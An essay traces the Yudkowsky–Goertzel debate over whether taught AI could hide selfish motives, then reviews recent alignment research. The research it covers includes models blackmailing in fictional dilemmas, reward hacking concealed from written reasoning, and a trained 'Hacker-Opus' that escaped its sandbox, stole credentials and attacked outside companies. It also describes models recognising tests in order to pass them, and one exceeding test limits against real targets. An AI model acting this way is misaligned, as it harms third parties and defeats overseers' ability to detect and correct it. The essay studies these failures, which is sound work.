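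Hutter recognised that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward, but he regarded this as a problem with any intelligence greater than ours. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many of the Singularity Institute's supporters wrote, later replied that it was a problem with pure reward learners and a good reason not to build them.

On the list, Yudkowsky pressed a different flaw. He claimed that AIXI could not solve, even in principle, some physically possible problems on which humans could easily earn the maximum reward. Goertzel answered that he neither saw nor believed this. The argument concerned situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player facing an exact copy of itself should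 cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice. Yudkowsky thought AIXI would miss this because it could not recognise itself in the other player. He stressed that the challenge measured success only by reward and had nothing to do with Friendliness, so it could not show that AIXI would harm its trainers.

Goertzel did not accept AIXI as a test of his readiness. He had not thought very hard about it and was typing his emails quickly between more urgent jobs. He wrote that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was little evidence of what his whole team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI was simple enough for anyone who knew how to program a mental ability to see whether AIXI had it. He argued that if Goertzel could not find what was deadly in AIXI, he did not know how to make Novamente safe, and that Goertzel's lack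 of time was one more sign that he was not ready.

Goertzel had a point, because he expected to find Novamente's flaws by experimenting with it, and nobody can experiment with AIXI. But builders would not find a silent failure by watching the system. They would have to foresee it, and the AIXI test measures that skill fairly well.

### Possible or probable?

Goertzel credited Yudkowsky with demonstrating that AI morality was a deep problem. He also agreed that a silent catastrophe "clearly could happen". But he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that supported even a rough, intuitive estimate of how likely it was. He also thought Yudkowsky's published writings had not ruled out a significant chance that AI morality would go right by accident.

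Yudkowsky conceded the last point. His conclusion came from an unpublished theory that he said would take a book to explain. According to this theory, a moral AI must contain a "critical string" of information that is too long to arise by chance. The string could come only from existing humans or from an infeasibly exact repetition of human evolution. A less moral AI that at least left people alive could have a shorter string, but it would still be too long to arise by chance, and builders would need just as much theory to create it. Yudkowsky also said that nobody could formally prove how likely a silent failure was, because it depended on the mistakes people tend to make. He said that every mistake about AI morality he had seen so far could lead to a silent failure.

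Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to treat him as an expert in a distant field, checking the conclusions Yudkowsky could explain and using them to judge how far to trust the rest. The AIXI puzzle was supposed to be one of these checks. This is a sensible way to deal with experts, but an insight into how AIXI plays games against copies of itself is only weak evidence about how likely a taught AI is to turn on its teachers.

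The critical string argument also leaves out the main possibility Goertzel had in mind, which was that people would teach human values to Novamente rather than leave them to appear by chance. The odds against producing a particular string of 100 bits by tossing a coin are about 1.3 × 10^30 to 1, but anyone who has the string can copy it in a moment. Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about whether teaching can pass on human values without a theory of what it must pass on, and the length of the string does not settle that.

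Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can know whether they need a theory without having one is too strong, and his own story is a counterexample. A reader can see without a systematic theory that a selfish AI might cooperate while it depends on its programmer, and that good behaviour would then be poor evidence of good motives. But builders who have not thought of this flaw will get no warning of it from the AI's behaviour.

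A theory can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes recognising in late 2002 the flaws in AI proposals he had made in 1997. In the post to Goertzel, he wrote that he wanted other builders to really fear being badly wrong, not just politely admit that they might be. His own mistakes partly support that wish, but they are also a reason to be careful about a theory that almost nobody else had been able to check.

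### What a passed test is worth

Invented numbers can show when experience could have helped Goertzel's team. Suppose the builders think their AI is equally likely to be Friendly or selfish. If either kind would pass every test, the odds are still 1 to 1 after 1,000 passes. If a selfish AI fails 1% of tests and a Friendly one never fails, the selfish AI has about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of passing 500 in a row, so 500 passes would raise the odds in favour of Friendliness to about 150 to 1. If the selfish AI fails only one test in 10,000, it will pass 500 in a row about 95% of the time, and the builders would need about 50,000 passes to reach the same odds.

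Early experiments therefore help builders detect a flawed system only if it misbehaves, and only if its misbehaviour differs from the ordinary mistakes of a Friendly AI that is still learning. The programmer in Yudkowsky's story sees bad behaviour and corrects it. But if a young Friendly AI would have misbehaved just as often, these incidents don't change the odds that the system is Friendly.

Goertzel had good reason to start with simple systems, since a young AI is probably worse at hiding its motives, but this advantage may not last. Suppose a selfish AI has a 1% chance of slipping in each of its first 200 tests, then learns never to slip again. If the odds that an AI is Friendly start out even, 200 passes raise them to about 7.5 to 1, and later passes don't raise them further. Builders could learn more from tests in which Friendly and selfish AIs would act differently, such as a chance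 to gain something while apparently unobserved. But they would design such a test only if they already suspected that the AI might be selfish, and it would work only if the AI didn't realise it was being tested.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute were collaborators as well as opponents. In 2008, the institute and Goertzel's company jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on code from Novamente. But two years later, when Goertzel blogged about his AGI work, people influenced by the institute commented that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone.

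In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) responded to the belief that anyone who advances towards AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for this belief, so he assembled one from four premises he had often heard.

One premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. He thought enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, but he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. On LessWrong, one commenter pointed to human psychopaths as evidence that intelligence does not require empathy, and another asked how much empathy people have for bacteria. But builders do not pick minds at random, so one can infer little about any actual project from this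 premise.

Supporters of the Scary Idea also held that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might quickly stop respecting them. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they had already changed a great deal and existed in many forms. A LessWrong commenter replied that the main difficulty was getting roughly human values into a machine at all, which most AGI programmers seemed to underestimate. Goertzel's answer is hard to reconcile with his 2002 argument that a value as specific as being good to humans would probably not survive self-modification. The two views are consistent only if human values can change a great deal and still count as having survived.

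Another premise was that a hard takeoff was fairly likely once an AGI reached a certain level, and that people would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. The last premise was that a hard takeoff would very probably end in disaster unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design. Goertzel had no strong sense of this probability. He thought it would depend on many features of the AGI, and that researchers would identify these features over years and decades of work with early systems.

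As in 2003, Goertzel objected that showing something is possible does not show that it is likely. Some LessWrong commenters answered that human extinction would be bad enough to worry about even if it was unlikely. One noted that events with a 1% chance happen quite often, unlike the absurdly improbable threats in philosophers' puzzles. This is a good argument for caution, but it does not support the claim that disaster is highly likely. Goertzel also thought waiting was harmful, because people were dying of diseases that an AGI might cure and humanity might need AGI's help to survive its other technologies.

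Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, continued the argument with Goertzel in 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) started from their points of agreement, including that humanity was on a risky course. By April, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), they were discussing convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that would help an AI achieve almost any final goal. Muehlhauser said that the argument for such goals did not depend on separate AGIs competing for resources. If the argument is sound, the trouble with Yudkowsky's selfish AI could arise much more widely, because an AI with almost any final goal would have a reason to please people while it depended on them and might lose that reason when it no longer did.

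Some of the institute's supporters relied on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A reader of the second dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel thought this was a poor way to persuade AI researchers, because they could reply that they cared about what was possible in practice. The reader preferred to point out that neither Goertzel nor his critics knew anything useful about which goals were compatible with very high intelligence, which is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

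### Proof or artificial toddlers

Goertzel doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a real machine would depend on current physics, which scientists might revise. It would also need a mathematically exact goal, but he thought human values were vague and always changing, and that people understood them largely through empathy and experience. He thought an AGI could best learn them by interacting with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable.

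A LessWrong commenter agreed that a complete proof was not feasible, and thought that one would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself. But the commenter saw many options between waiting for a proof and hoping for the best, and said that AI researchers seemed to be taking no precautions. The commenter also worried that someone might publish or steal the code of an early AGI that could improve itself. Each time the AI designed a successor, more checking would reduce the risk of error but slow the work, so the least careful group could move fastest.

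Goertzel's alternative was to build "artificial toddlers" and other early-stage AGIs, such as helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study the ethics and intelligence of these systems and develop a theory of both from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He accepted that malicious people might misuse the early systems, or hurry to build a superhuman AGI that did harm of its own accord. He called these risks different from the Scary Idea, although one LessWrong commenter had always considered them part of it.

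By 2010, Goertzel expected builders to have a theory before they created a superhuman AI, but he wanted them to derive it from experiments. Yudkowsky wanted the theory before the experiments began. Goertzel thought believers in the Scary Idea would object to his plan because a toddler AGI might undergo a hard takeoff. The plan largely meets that objection if he was right that takeoff would come late and after a gradual rise, but it does not meet the one Yudkowsky had raised in 2003. Another LessWrong commenter compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has tested. Nobody can test how a toddler will behave when it no longer needs its teachers. If it cooperates only because it depends on them, a theory based on its behaviour could wrongly predict that it will keep cooperating as an adult.

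## What trained AI models have shown

Large language models can discuss moral problems well enough for people to test how far a lesson generalises, which no AI could do in 2004. Their developers first train them to predict vast amounts of text, most of it by human authors, and then train them to behave as assistants. This later training combines examples of good answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score works more like the reward button in Goertzel's Webmind than like the corrections in Yudkowsky's design, which were meant to give the AI evidence about a goal it already had.

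Many of these models now also work as agents, using software tools to take actions such as sending emails or running programs.

### Moral lessons in new situations

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI agents from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models blackmailed a man called Kyle after learning from a company's emails that he was about to wipe them and was having an affair.

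In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In tests that tempted it to do these things, it did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then had the model answer such dilemmas under an instruction to think carefully about what was right and be open with people, and removed the instruction before training on the answers. In these answers, the AI was more likely to reason about its values as well as behave well. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

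They also tried conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable aim by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and the model gave advice without using tools or taking action. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a short piece of text) worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the tests.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
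|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice had to be good. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

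Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on advice improved the results of this audit, while training on dilemmas like the tests did not. They saw a similar difference between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

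Another experiment used documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved admirably. Training on them reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not deal with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model's moral training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what it absorbed from human text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Anthropic's earlier moral training consisted almost entirely of chat, which left a gap when the model began to act as an agent. In one test, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

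These results favour Goertzel in one important way. Moral lessons changed a model's behaviour in situations the lessons had not covered. The teachers also learned how to teach by trial and error. Their first method worked badly and later ones worked well, though they still do not fully understand why. But the experiments also support Yudkowsky's belief that an AI needs to know what its goals are for, since examples of good conduct had much less effect than examples with reasons.

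It is harder to tell whether a model has adopted the reasons it gives or has only learned to produce them. After constitution training, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Opus 4.5. But models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less, so they had learned more than how to recite it.

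Novamente would have started without any concept of a happy person, whereas a language model learns such concepts from human text before its moral training begins. Claude's progress is therefore weak evidence that Novamente would have learned to value happy people by feeling pleasure in their company.

The test results may also make the models look better behaved than they are. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but that it had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers altered its internal activity to weaken this awareness, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found newer models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers, none of which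 the blackmail tests would have revealed.

In December, Lindsey (2026) summarised Anthropic's experience more pessimistically in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some lessons carry over much better than others. But builders cannot assume that a model will apply a lesson in other contexts because it has passed the test they had in mind.

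Kutasov and colleagues also gave small Claude models the constitution training followed by reinforcement learning, and found that the improvement persisted. However, the reinforcement learning tasks themselves rewarded harmless behaviour, so this was a very weak test of whether the earlier training would last. Goertzel feared goal drift in an AI that rewrites itself using its own slightly faulty judgement, whereas humans directed both rounds of training here.

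### Flaws behind good behaviour

A trained system can do well for the wrong reason without any wish to deceive. OpenAI gives the example of a medical program that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of recognising the disease. Its results looked right on the training images. The same thing can happen when a grader scores a system's work, because the score is only a stand-in for what the designers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from Yudkowsky's institute, points out that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passed tests stand in for working code. A model that finds a way to score highly without doing the task as intended is reward hacking.

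Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of feedback hiding this behaviour. In a small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end (figures quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

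If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its words would have thought it was hacking less. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

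This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's warning that correction can remove the symptom and leave the flaw. The researchers could still find the hacks by examining the solutions, though, so the failure was not completely silent. They also learned something from a small run that they could apply to larger ones. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) used the result to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some of its own runs had trained on written reasoning by accident, although it worked hard to prevent this mistake.

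*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) comes closer to the case that worried Yudkowsky. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about malicious goals and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

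Teachers who had tested this model only in conversation would have concluded that they had fixed it. But the researchers found remedies, including more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also made the cheating less likely to spread into other bad behaviour. The experiment shows that chat training can leave a hidden fault, but not how often the fault would arise by itself, because the researchers had supplied the information about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it.

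In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. The model seemed well behaved in tests that had no clear grader and where misbehaviour would not bring a high reward, but it would do serious harm when there was a score to win. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies to get the answers. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real, then attacked it. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

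Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, as AIXI might if it could seize the button. Unlike Yudkowsky's selfish AI, it was not waiting for a chance to take over. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task in front of it. A test with a grader exposed Hacker-Opus at once, but the researchers found it very hard to recognise from ordinary tests of behaviour. They knew what to look for because they had created the problem themselves.

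Released models have had related faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it exceeded the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. Claude models had also broken into real systems during other tests, which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It suspects that reward hacking in training contributed to the incidents, but does not think it was the only cause.

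Goertzel's supporters could point to cases where builders noticed problems during training. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff saw a model in training addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding many disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. They went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments. Later that spring they flagged more than 10% of their environments for various faults, although human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. These efforts may be working. Cawley (2026) reported in December, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

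Progress of this kind depends on symptoms that people can see, and some are becoming harder to see. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In all these cases, people chose the training and could return to an earlier version. Nobody has watched a model rewrite itself many times without supervision, so the goal-drift part of the dispute remains almost untested.

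### What Yudkowsky and Goertzel think now

Yudkowsky now opposes building a superhuman AI with methods like today's. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that doing so would kill everyone on Earth, and they call for an international halt. They say that engineers grow modern AIs instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the AI behaves well enough, but, they argue, nobody knows what goals those numbers produce.

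Their main comparison is with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky had used a similar example, contraception, in his 2002 reply to Zero Powers. There he used it to illustrate a problem that a Friendly AI could avoid, since its designers would give it the reasons for its goals. The book uses evolution to illustrate what to expect from AI training. Yudkowsky's view of drives without reasons has hardly changed, but the machines people built resemble evolved animals more than they resemble his design.

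The experiments with Claude complicate this comparison. Training on reasons affected conduct well outside the training examples, whereas evolution had no way to give reasons. Hacker-Opus also acquired a fairly predictable motive, since its training rewarded high scores and it came to seek them. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these models are still too weak to show what they would do with more power. They stress that engineers must succeed on the first attempt with an AI strong enough to kill them, and can practise only on weaker ones. This is the old worry about silent failure, and tests of controllable models do not fully resolve it.

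Goertzel replied to the book in an essay, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025). He accepts that nobody can be certain AGI will not lead to human extinction, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares wrongly treat this uncertainty as a reason to expect doom. He made the same complaint in 2003 and 2010. He still objects to treating an AGI as a mind picked at random, because its builders choose its architecture and shape its experience. In his view, values and intelligence develop together through that experience, so the mere possibility of a brilliant mind with terrible goals is little evidence about the minds people are likely to make.

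That is a fair reply to an argument about random minds but a weaker one to an argument about training, because Anthropic's staff also chose their models' architecture and shaped their experience, and their audits still missed serious faults. Goertzel can answer that language models are a poor guide, since he does not expect them to become AGIs by themselves and is developing a different kind of system, OpenCog Hyperon. If so, the encouraging results from Claude's moral education are not strong evidence for his approach either.

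Goertzel's emphasis has changed more than his conclusion. In 2002 he worried most about where a value was in the AI's mind and whether it would survive. He now focuses more on who builds AGI and why, and he favours open, decentralised development over control by a few companies or governments. Wider participation could bring in more human values and expose more mistakes. It would also make it harder to get everyone to stop and retrain a dangerous model, as Anthropic could with its own when it noticed the notes to the reviewer.
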